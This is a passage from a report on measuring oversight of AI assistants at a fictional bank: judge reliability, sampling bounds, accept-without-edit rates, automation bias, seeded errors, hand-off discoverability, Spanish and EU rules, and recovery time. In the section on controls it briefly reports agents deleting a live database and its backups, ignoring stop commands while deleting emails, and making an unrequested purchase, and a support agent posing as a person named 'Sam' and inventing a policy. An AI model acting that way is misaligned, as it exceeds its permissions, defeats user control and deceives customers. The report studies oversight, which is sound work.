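The gate would probably perform better with real customers than it did in the study, because the simulated conversations included extra cases of the kinds it handles badly. The human count of 23 defects is also uncertain, because it comes from a single analyst's review. In a separate check of 80 conversations, one annotator found defects in 15 and another in 9, but only 8 conversations were on both lists. The annotators agreed on 90% of the conversations, mostly because neither found a defect.

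Zhang and colleagues conclude that automated judging is a "regression floor", a cheap, constant check for the return of known faults, and that human review should remain the main evidence of quality. A bank can test whether faults detected by its own system affect the final verdict by feeding in a conversation with a known serious fault and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### What a sample can show

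When reviewers find no faults in a sample, the true rate may still be above zero. If a share p of all items is faulty, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper 95% bound on the true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the bank's reviewers found no unsupported claims among 400, the upper bound under the rule of three would be 0.75%, or 300 unsupported claims a week. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would have to check 3,000 claims and find none unsupported. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every unsupported claim. If they notice only 80%, the bound for 400 claims rises to about 0.94%.

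The rule also requires independent items, but faults tend to cluster. The bank's 400 claims come from 100 answers. If a fault always affected every claim in an answer, the claims would count as only 100 independent items, and the upper bound would be 3% instead of 0.75%. If some of those answers came from the same conversation, a cautious bank would count conversations rather than answers.

For samples that contain faults, the bank can use a cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole conversations at random many times and recalculates the rate each time. The spread of these rates shows the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied this method to 65,704 pairs of comments from only 82 scientific papers, redrawing the papers 10,000 times. The method doesn't work for a sample with no faults, because every redraw will also have none.

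Rare but dangerous topics need their own sample. Suppose 200 of the bank's 10,000 weekly answers concern mortgage deadlines. A random sample of 100 answers would include about two of them, too few to measure their fault rate. The bank could instead review 100 mortgage-deadline answers and 100 others. If it found 10 faulty answers in the first group and 4 in the second, it could report rates of 10% and 4%. The overall rate must weight each group by its share of the traffic, which gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 4%, or about 4.1%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 7%.

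A similar design can help check the judge. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people review about 300 machine-written explanations a week. The sample includes explanations that the judge passed, that went out after revision and that the system dropped, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. At the bank, reviewing only the flagged answers would reveal the judge's false alarms but not the faults it missed.

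Like complaints, thumbs-down clicks are not a random sample. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) examines early feedback on an Adobe assistant from ten organisations. Users gave no feedback on 76% of interactions, about 30% of all the feedback came from one person, and two organisations gave none. Negative ratings made up 55% of the feedback and appeared on 13% of all interactions, but neither figure is an error rate.

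The ratings are also likely to miss answers that look right but are wrong, which Adobe's team considers the most severe mistakes. A customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to click thumbs-down, so the share of negative ratings could fall if the assistant's mistakes became more convincing.

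## Accept-without-edit rate

The accept-without-edit rate is the share of drafts that reviewers pass on unchanged. It takes almost no effort to collect, because software can compare every draft with the text that finally went out. This also gives a fuller record than customers' thumbs-down clicks. However, a high rate doesn't prove that the drafts were good, because reviewers may pass on drafts without checking them, and the log doesn't show which drafts were checked.

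### Which drafts to count

Suppose the fictional bank's assistant drafts 1,250 replies to complaints in a month. Staff open 1,000 of the drafts and settle the other complaints by phone. They discard 50 of the opened drafts and send replies based on the other 950. Of those replies, 875 match the draft exactly and 45 differ from it by only a few characters.

| Denominator | Exact match | Exact match or small edit |
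|---|---|---|
| All drafts written (1,250) | 70% | 73.6% |
| Drafts opened (1,000) | 87.5% | 92% |
| Replies sent that began as a draft (950) | 92.1% | 96.8% |

The bank could report an accept-without-edit rate anywhere from 70% to 97% for the same month, depending on the denominator. The number of drafts opened is the best denominator for judging how well staff review, because it excludes drafts nobody reviewed and includes discarded drafts, which reflect some of the reviewers' most important decisions.

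Most of the available evidence comes from hospitals, where assistants draft replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare workers in New York and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the study covered more than 55,000 messages. The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages got no reply. The 19.4% is therefore more likely a share of replies than of all drafts, which would mean staff used only about 4% of the drafts. If it were a share of all drafts, staff would have used a draft for about 97% of their replies, which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of use as low.

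In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks. For each of 919 replies, the clinician chose to start from the draft or from a blank page. They chose the draft 529 times (58%), but in 302 of those cases less than 10% of the reply's wording matched the draft. Some clinicians may have opened the draft by mistake and then deleted it. The other 227 replies, with at least 10% matching, made up 43% of those started from a draft and 25% of all replies. The hospital had disabled immediate sending of drafts as a safety measure, and none of these percentages is an accept-without-edit rate.

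Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list three other live trials in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the 17.5% trial, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. Another study in the review counted a draft as accepted if the physician would send it or edit it, so its acceptance rate excluded only outright rejections. Before a bank compares its own rate with a published one, it has to check whether the published rate includes edited drafts.

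### Measuring the size of an edit

Firms that want to count lightly edited drafts as accepted need a measure of how much changed. One such measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It measures the amount of typing, which can have little to do with the importance of the change. If a draft tells a customer "We will not refund the £30 charge", a reviewer can reverse the decision by deleting four characters. Rewriting the greeting and the closing line might change a hundred characters without affecting the substance. Firms should therefore count any change to an amount, a date or a "not" as a real edit, however short.

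The Dutch study used two scores, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, which measure how many single words two texts share, regardless of order. In the 227 replies that kept at least 10% of the draft's wording, the median scores were 86% and 51%. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret the 86% as the share of the draft that clinicians used. They also report that clinicians "adjusted" 18% of the words, but that figure comes from comparing the lengths of the draft and the reply, so replacing every word with a different one would count as zero adjustment.

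Before any reviewer sees a draft, a firm can also estimate how much editing it would need. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used 146,000 message conversations from an American hospital, mostly to train models. For the evaluation, a language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. Any sentence in the clinician's reply with no match in the draft counted as an expected addition, and any part of the draft with no match in the reply counted as an expected deletion. The "edit-F1" score combines the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered with the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.

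Three small models without special training scored an average of 0.10 on one test set and 0.16 on another. The best averages after adaptation were 0.14 and 0.20. Seegmiller and colleagues say the score is the expected reduction in editing work if additions and deletions take equal effort, so even the adapted models would save at most a fifth of that work on average. This may understate the savings, because a clinician may send an adequate draft even if they would have written something else. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

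Accepting more text doesn't necessarily save time. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept at least 10% of a draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34 for the blank-page group, and the total times were about the same.

### Good drafts or absent review

Three quantities determine the accept-without-edit rate: the share of drafts that are wrong (e), the share of correct drafts that reviewers accept unchanged (a) and the share of wrong drafts that they accept unchanged (b).

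accept-without-edit rate = (1 − e)a + eb

Suppose two teams at the bank each open 1,000 drafts, and 5% of the drafts are wrong in both cases.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct drafts (a) | 0.90 | 0.874 |
| Acceptance of wrong drafts (b) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Correct drafts accepted | 855 of 950 | 830 of 950 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Accept-without-edit rate | 87.5% | 87.5% |
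| Wrong drafts accepted, as a share of all drafts | 2% | 4.5% |

The teams have the same accept-without-edit rate, but team B sends out more than twice as many wrong drafts. Each team changes or discards 125 drafts. Thirty of team A's 125 were wrong, compared with five of team B's, so nearly all the drafts team B changed or discarded were already correct.

A rise in the rate is just as hard to interpret, because better drafts and more careless review can raise it by almost the same amount. If a better model cut team A's wrong drafts from 5% to 1%, the team's rate would rise from 87.5% to 89.5%, and the share of drafts that went out wrong would fall from 2% to 0.4%. If the drafts stayed the same but team A's reviewers became as careless with wrong drafts as team B's, the rate would rise to 90% and the share that went out wrong would rise to 4.5%.

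A very high rate is easier to interpret, because if reviewers accept more drafts than are correct, some of the accepted drafts must be wrong. If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers accept 98%, then at least 3% of all drafts were wrong and still went out. To use this test, the bank needs to estimate the share of drafts that are wrong, which it can do by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of drafts before anyone edits them.

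### Automation bias among physicians

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem the system didn't flag. According to the report, the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a figure from one workplace may not hold in another.

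In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review 18 drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency that the draft treated as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft without any edits, and only one physician corrected all four errors.

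The physicians' b was therefore about 0.40, the same as team A's. But editing a draft doesn't always fix it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the errors. Since they sent at most 45% of the wrong drafts unedited, at least about a third of the errors they missed were in messages they had edited.

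The bank's formula therefore understates the harm, because it counts every edited draft as not accepted, even if the edit left the error in. The bank also needs a miss rate, the share of wrong drafts whose error reaches the customer, edited or not. If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers miss errors as often as these physicians did, 3.3% of all drafts will go out with an error, compared with the 2% calculated from b alone.

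The study covers only 80 decisions about wrong drafts, and no real patient was at risk, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. It still shows that reviewers' opinions of an assistant are a poor substitute for measuring b. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group each physician was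 in.

In the trial, wrong advice led to worse reasoning than right advice did. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. The trial measured the quality of reasoning, which can't be converted into a value for b.

### Seeded errors

Both experiments used seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately planted in a draft to see whether the reviewer catches them. A bank can do the same in its normal review queue. It takes a draft that an expert has confirmed as correct, changes one fact, and sends it to a reviewer among ordinary drafts. The share of these drafts that reviewers accept unchanged is an estimate of b, and the share that still contain the error after review is an estimate of the miss rate.

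Alternatively, the bank could have experts recheck the drafts that reviewers accepted. They would find that 2.3% of team A's accepted drafts were wrong, against 5.1% of team B's. The bank would need to recheck roughly 680 accepted drafts from each team to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Fewer than 20 drafts with seeded errors per team would be enough, because the bank already knows they are all wrong. Measuring b precisely would take more seeded drafts. If reviewers accepted 16 of 40, the estimate of b would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 55%.

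Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Staff should know that the bank seeds errors, since secret testing would probably damage trust, but they shouldn't know when or in which drafts. The share of seeded drafts also has to stay low. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may fall as a system becomes more reliable. If so, extra errors in the queue would make reviewers look more careful than they are in normal work. In the physician study, 22% of the drafts contained errors, far more than the bank's 5%. Adding ten seeded drafts a month to a team's 1,000 would raise the share of wrong drafts only from 5% to about 6%, but the team would need four months to collect 40 results.

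Artificial errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers and asked people to rate 50 of them. In 34% of cases, the raters found that the text no longer flowed from one sentence to the next, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer might notice the clumsy sentence but miss the false fact. The safest source of seeded errors is the bank's own record of assistant mistakes that staff have confirmed.

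Errors of omission are especially difficult to seed and to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. People may differ, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the physicians in the message study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each.

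That comparison rests on only four drafts, and whether reviewers catch an omission depends on what else they can see. A physician could find the missing warning about the child by reading the patient's message. In a similar example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and the physician replaced that with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft would have prompted that question. The bank should therefore seed omissions as well as wrong facts, for example by deleting the deadline for taking a complaint further, and show reviewers the customer's letter beside the draft.

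The bank also has to stop seeded drafts from reaching customers, because its queue contains real complaints, whereas the physicians were replying to fictitious patients. The software should block every seeded draft at the point of sending, even if the reviewer approved it, and then return the correct draft for a normal review. The bank should test this block before it seeds anything. It should also exclude seeded drafts from the ordinary accept-without-edit rate, because they would otherwise change the figure they help to explain.

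### Legal work and financial services

*From Process to Evidence* describes the same two measurements for lawyers, who have a professional duty to review AI-assisted filings. A firm needs to know how often its lawyers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. According to the paper, studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a lawyer is to notice. So there are some estimates of e for legal work but none of b.

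Even an estimate of e can be useful. The paper cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. If a firm's tool had a 17% error rate and its lawyers accepted 90% of answers unchanged, at least 7% of all answers would be both faulty and accepted. The firm's own error rate could be higher or lower, since that depends on the tool and the questions.

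Omissions are a more serious problem in a legal draft than in a reply to a patient. A lawyer can look up a citation to check that the case exists, but nothing in the draft shows that the assistant missed a controlling case. *From Process to Evidence* argues that the only way to find such a gap is to redo the research. If that is right, the miss rate for omitted authorities will stay high however carefully lawyers read the draft, and a firm that wants to lower it has to pay for some independent research.

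*EnterpriseVal* uses a "false acceptance rate" for financial services, which is the share of defective outputs that reviewers let through. This is close to b. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) proposes a warning sign that is easier to measure, designed for AI-assisted home search but potentially adaptable to comparing mortgages. It combines the share of recommendations that people act on without changes and the share of explanations that they open. High acceptance with few explanations opened suggests that people aren't checking. The paper gives no data on how well this works.

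The bank could log whether a reviewer opened the fee table and how long the draft was on screen. An approval after four seconds is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read a 300-word letter. A longer time is weak evidence that they did, because they may have been answering the phone. These logs can help the bank decide where to seed errors, but they can't replace seeding.

### Remedies

The best evidence for any remedy comes from a second randomised trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light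 signal. The ratings were averaged across three models from different families.

Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or very small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. The traffic light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. It would be less useful, and perhaps harmful, when all the models make the same error, because a green light would then appear beside a wrong answer.

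Showing the assistant's own uncertainty has weaker support. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared AI responses, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

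These participants were not professionals reviewing work in their own field, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for accuracy to improve. The result is still a warning for the bank, because a reviewer who sees three shaded words in a draft may check those words and trust the rest. The signals behind such displays are also often poor at identifying confident errors.

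If a firm requires a check before anything goes out, some people may still approve work without reading it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing research literature in which a person has to approve each stage. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking, though this was a survey answer and not a record of what they did. The paper also cites earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance by adding steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion.

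One such step is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the draft. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and the public deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. At the bank, a complaint handler could choose "refund" or "no refund" before the draft appears. That would take a few seconds and expose any disagreement about the decision, though it wouldn't help with a wrong date in the draft. Asking the handler to write a full reply first would catch more but remove the reason for having a draft.

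Stricter review can also make reviewers reject good drafts. Medical Economics describes research in which AI alone did better than people, and having a person double-check it made the results significantly worse. Suppose a forced check lowers team A's acceptance of wrong drafts from 0.40 to 0.20 but also lowers its acceptance of correct drafts from 0.90 to 0.70. For every 1,000 drafts, the team would stop ten more wrong ones and edit or discard 190 more correct ones. That may be worthwhile if the errors concern mortgage deadlines, but probably not if they concern branch opening hours. Some of the unnecessary changes could also introduce mistakes.

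The bank can test whether the check's benefits outweigh its drawbacks by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and planting the same errors in the drafts both groups review. It should compare the groups' miss rates, acceptance of correct drafts and time per reply, because the fall in the accept-without-edit rate, from 87.5% to 67.5% in this example, would not show whether the extra edits improved the replies.

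## Control discoverability

Customers need a way to bypass an assistant when they spot a mistake in its answer or it can't solve their problem. Control discoverability is the share of these customers who find a control for doing so, such as a button that connects them to a person, without help and within a set time.

### The controls to test

At least six controls matter in a regulated service.

| Control | Example at the fictional bank | Successful outcome |
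|---|---|---|
| Reach a person | A customer doesn't recognise a card payment | An employee deals with the payment |
| Correct a fact | The assistant is using an old address | The bank's record has the new address |
| Stop or undo an action | The assistant has set up the wrong transfer | The money stays in the account or comes back |
| See the source | The assistant quotes a £4 withdrawal fee | The customer reads the fee table in force |
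| Refuse automated handling | A customer doesn't want software alone to decide a loan application | An employee decides it |
| Complain | A customer received wrong advice | The bank registers the complaint and gives a reference number |

The bank should report a separate rate for each control, because an average could look good even if nobody could find how to stop a transfer.

The time limit also has to suit the control. A minute may be reasonable for finding a person, but it is often too long for stopping an action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. For a bank transfer, a confirmation step or a way to reverse the payment would be more useful than a stop button.

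Some people find the control, but it doesn't work. A director at Meta repeatedly sent commands from her phone telling an agent to stop deleting her emails, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues classified 42 incidents as failed stops or hand-offs, 81 as cases where users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent, and 42 as harm that users couldn't repair. An incident can be in several categories, and the counts come from public reports, so they don't show how common these failures are.

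Users often had no option between letting the agent run and switching it off. The options depended on both the model and how the firm had set up the agent. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen, which it couldn't have done in a set-up that only let it report prices. A bank therefore has to test the controls in the app its customers use.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, discusses what such a middle option should look like. "Intervenability" means that a person can temporarily step into an automated process without shutting it down. The controls should be quick to reach, and users should be able to end an intervention easily and undo its effects where necessary. It should always be clear whether the person or the system is in charge. Herrmann ranks interventions in six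 levels by mental effort, from pausing a process or rejecting a decision to changing several linked processes while watching for side effects. Bank customers would mostly need the two lowest levels, which include correcting a decision in their own case.

Herrmann also points out that people avoid emergency stop buttons when restarting the system is slow or costly. A bank customer might likewise avoid a hand-off if it meant losing the conversation and explaining everything again. These requirements come from theory and examples, and Herrmann notes that no empirical studies have yet derived any. The bank can use them as a design checklist, but they don't show which designs customers can use.

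### The funnel

Suppose the bank recruits 200 people and asks each of them to use its chat to sort out a £240 card payment they didn't make. The assistant can't investigate payments, so they all need to reach a person.

| Stage | People | Share of all 200 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a person | 200 | 100% | – |
| Use a channel that has a hand-off | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| Notice the hand-off | 165 | 82.5% | 92% |
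| Open it within a minute | 150 | 75% | 91% |
| Reach an employee | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| Have the matter dealt with | 110 | 55% | 92% |

Control discoverability is 75% by the definition used here, but a bank could use a similar name for the share of people who could reach an employee (60%) or the share who got what they came for (55%). The largest loss is among the 30 people who opened the hand-off but reached nobody. More staff might help them, but a bigger button wouldn't.

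The bank could also raise the 75% to 83% by excluding the 20 people whose version of the app had no hand-off. It should keep them in the denominator, because a missing control is the most complete failure of discoverability.

Published measurements of hand-offs from AI assistants seem to be scarce, so the closest evidence concerns other controls. Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products for ways to give feedback on AI output, such as a thumbs-down button (*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, 2026). Eight had none. Some products had a feedback control on their website but not in their mobile version, so a bank that tests only its website could miss that a control is absent on mobile. Controls were harder to find when users had to hover over the answer, press and hold it, or open a menu.

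Users can notice a control without knowing what it does. Frik and colleagues tested a prototype feedback tool with 13 eBay users. All noticed the thumbs icons below the AI's answer, but some didn't fully understand what they were for. When the problem seemed serious, some skipped the icons and looked in menus for a way to report it, or wanted to tell the chatbot directly. A bank customer with a fraudulent payment might likewise ignore a small icon marked "Help" and type "I need someone to look at this".

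The bank should count a customer as having found the hand-off once they type a request for it. If the assistant ignores the request, the bank should count that failure at the next stage of the funnel. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that some chatbots recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular words, so the test should include many ways of asking. People should also check the results, because a judge can miss a failed hand-off if its scoring scheme has no category for one.

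Customers also need to know that they are talking to software, because people who believe they are already talking to an employee have no reason to look for one. Wang and colleagues describe one incident in which the software company Cursor's AI support agent signed its replies "Sam" and told customers about a policy that didn't exist. The customers took this as an official statement from a company representative.

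Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for the bank's funnel. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people use a chatbot that recommends laptops. Five had problems with discoverability or navigation. Three of the seven opened the comparison panel while looking for the explanation of the ranking and needed someone to redirect them, so they would count as failures in the funnel. Yet ratings for ease and satisfaction were high, and six of the seven said they would use or try such a chatbot.

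The most severe problem was the explanation itself, which four people found hard to interpret. It showed each laptop's mismatches as "penalties", and one participant thought the scale ran in the wrong direction. A customer who finds and opens a source but can't understand it hasn't got the outcome the control is meant to provide. Schott and colleagues chose a small sample to discover problems, so their results can't give a reliable failure rate. They also didn't test hand-offs to a person.

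### Task tests and logs

In a task test, the bank gives everyone a task that requires the control, so it knows that everyone needed it and can see where each person got stuck. If 75% of 200 people find the control, the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 80%, which is precise enough to detect a large drop after a redesign.

The wording of a task can give away the control being tested. Participants told to "Use the chat to reach an adviser" know that a hand-off exists, while those told "You don't recognise this payment, so sort it out" have to discover it. Unlike customers, recruited participants aren't losing their own money, and they may keep searching because they are paid to take part.

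Logs record real customers with real problems, but they don't identify the customers who wanted a person and gave up. If only people who need the hand-off use it, then:

share of conversations handed off = share that need a person × share of those in which the customer finds the hand-off

Suppose the bank has 4,000 conversations a week and hands off 120 of them, or 3%. Very different situations could produce that figure.

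| | Few need a person | Many need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that need a person | 160 (4%) | 600 (15%) |
| Customers who find the hand-off | 75% | 20% |
| Conversations handed off | 120 | 120 |
| Customers who needed a person and didn't find one | 40 | 480 |

Low use of a hand-off therefore doesn't prove that few people wanted it, since some may not have found it. To check, the bank could ask a random sample of customers whose conversations ended without a hand-off whether they had tried to reach a person. If 12% said yes, that would be about 470 of the other 3,880 conversations, and discoverability would be about 20%. The estimate would be rough, because the customers who reply may not be typical.

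The bank can also show a more prominent button to a random half of customers. If 9% of them use it, compared with 3% of the others, the old button was reaching only about a third of the people who would use a more visible one. Some of the extra users might have had questions that the assistant could answer, so staff should record which cases needed a person. Counting customers who phone the bank soon after a chat would also help, although this misses those who give up.

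### Targets that reward hiding the hand-off

Many firms want their assistants to close conversations without staff because this saves money. In the example above, the bank's assistant closes 97% of conversations this way. Suppose 160 customers need a person each week and 120 of them find the hand-off. If the bank moves the hand-off into a menu where only 30% of them find it, hand-offs fall to 48 and the share of conversations closed without staff rises to 98.8%. This looks like an improvement on the bank's dashboard, but the number of customers who need a person and don't reach one has risen from 40 to 112.

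A bank could create this incentive unintentionally, but the CFPB suggested that replacing people with technology may be a deliberate choice to raise revenue or reduce losses, since automated systems may be less likely to waive fees or negotiate. It did not measure how often this happens.

A target that rewards transfers would also cause trouble. If the assistant transferred everyone immediately, discoverability would be 100%, but customers with urgent problems would wait behind people asking about opening hours. A better target counts a conversation as closed only if the customer's problem was solved. The bank should publish it alongside the whole funnel for customers who needed a person.

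### Older, disabled and distressed users

An overall rate can hide the fact that some groups can't find a control. Suppose 40 of the bank's 200 testers are 65 or older, and 18 of them (45%) open the hand-off within a minute, compared with 132 of the 160 younger testers (82.5%). The estimate for older testers is rough because it comes from only 40 people, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 60%, but the gap is large enough to justify a redesign and a larger test with older customers.

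Ordinary recruitment tends to leave out the people who would struggle most. Both usability studies required fluent English, and everyone in the laptop study used a laptop or desktop computer. The CFPB warned that customers with limited English may find it particularly hard to get help from a chatbot that responds only to certain phrases. Testers should therefore include customers who use the service in a second language and those who use it on a phone.

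Disabled customers may need a different route to the same control. A blind customer can't identify a button if a screen reader announces it only as "button", however obvious it is on the screen. In the laptop study, the microphone cut off after a short pause for both people who dictated their requests, and they had to press it again. This is a nuisance for customers who can type, but it could stop those who can't. The bank should record how long each person took as well as whether they met the limit, because a screen-reader user who needs two minutes has a different problem from one who never finds the control.

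Distress is harder to test, since the bank shouldn't frighten people to see how they behave. The CFPB's collection of complaints suggests some situations to include. One customer with a card payment due that day got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another was disputing a debt with a company where they had no account, and the chat kept telling them to log in. The bank could use both as tasks and have people attempt the second while logged out. It could also interview willing customers who have recently reported fraud or a death in the family about how they reached someone.

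### Rules on reaching a person

The CFPB's report describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach an employee, but it doesn't give customers a right to reach one. In a footnote, the agency said that the report imposed no obligations and did not interpret any law. Banks must still obey consumer finance law when they use a chatbot. The CFPB now labels its press release about the report as archived content that may be outdated.

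Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A firm relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article would normally cover a loan refusal made by software alone, but not an answer about a withdrawal fee. It sets no time limit for finding or reaching a human.

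Spain's customer service law is much more specific. *Ley 10/2025* (2025), published in the official gazette (BOE), bans firms from using chatbots or answering machines as the only form of customer service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person from its main menu at any point in the conversation. The person must answer in real time and identify themselves. Firms must answer 95% of these requests "on average" in under three minutes. This wording mixes a percentage with an average, so the calculation is open to dispute.

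The three minutes start when the customer makes the request. In the bank's test, the 50 people who didn't open the hand-off in time would count only if they made a request later. Of the 150 who did open it in time, 120 (80%) reached someone, so the bank would miss the 95% target. If the bank hid the button so that only 40 people found it, and staff answered all 40 promptly, it would score 100%. Requiring the option to be in the main menu limits this tactic, but a firm still needs a task test to find out whether people notice it there.

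The law also requires firms to give priority to phone calls from disabled customers and those aged 65 or over. Firms must offer deaf and hard-of-hearing customers an alternative, such as text messaging or video interpretation in sign language.

The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and firms have until 28 December 2026 to adapt (KPMG, 2026). The binding provision sets this twelve-month period, although the preamble mentions six months. The law covers basic services such as energy, transport and finance, and other consumer businesses above a certain size, which could include a large private hospital group.

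Banks and insurers follow their own sector's rules first, and the general law fills the gaps. Palá Laguna (2026), in *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras*, notes that the same law reformed those sector rules, including the complaints procedure. A Spanish bank therefore can't assume the three-minute target applies to it in the same form. Firms in other sectors must measure service quality every year and pay for an outside audit, which checks that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. The law exempts financial firms from both duties because, according to its preamble, they already have overlapping internal controls and audits.

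## Time to recovery

A customer who reaches an employee can get their own problem corrected, but the firm also has to stop the assistant from repeating the mistake and tell everyone else who read it. A firm could report a time to recovery of minutes or weeks for the same failure, depending on which of these steps it counts as recovery.

### The six points of the clock

Suppose the fictional bank installs a new prompt at 9:00 on Monday 7 September 2026. The prompt leaves out an instruction about early repayment charges, and the assistant starts telling customers with fixed-rate mortgages that they can pay off their loans early without a charge. On Wednesday, a customer mentions this to a mortgage adviser, who reports it.

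| Point | When | Time since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | Mon 7 September, 9:00 | 0 |
| Fault detected | Wed 9 September, 14:00 | 53 hours |
| Harm contained: the bank switches off mortgage answers | Wed 9 September, 14:20 | 53 hours 20 minutes |
| System fixed: the bank restores the old prompt | Wed 9 September, 15:00 | 54 hours |
| Affected customers identified | Fri 18 September | 11 days |
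| Last customer corrected | Mon 5 October | 28 days |

The team running the assistant could truthfully report a recovery time of one hour, measured from detection to the restored prompt, even though some customers had the wrong information for four weeks.

Switching off mortgage answers prevents only part of the harm. A customer who read the wrong answer on Monday might still pay off the loan on Thursday and face a charge of thousands of pounds. The bank should therefore start contacting customers before it has a complete list of those affected, beginning with those who have recently asked for a settlement figure.

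The end point also needs a definition. "Corrected" could mean that the bank sent a message, that the customer read it, or that the bank refunded a charge. For customers who lost money, only the refund should count. Some customers will never reply, so the bank should report how many cases it corrected within 7, 14 and 28 days, and how many customers it couldn't reach.

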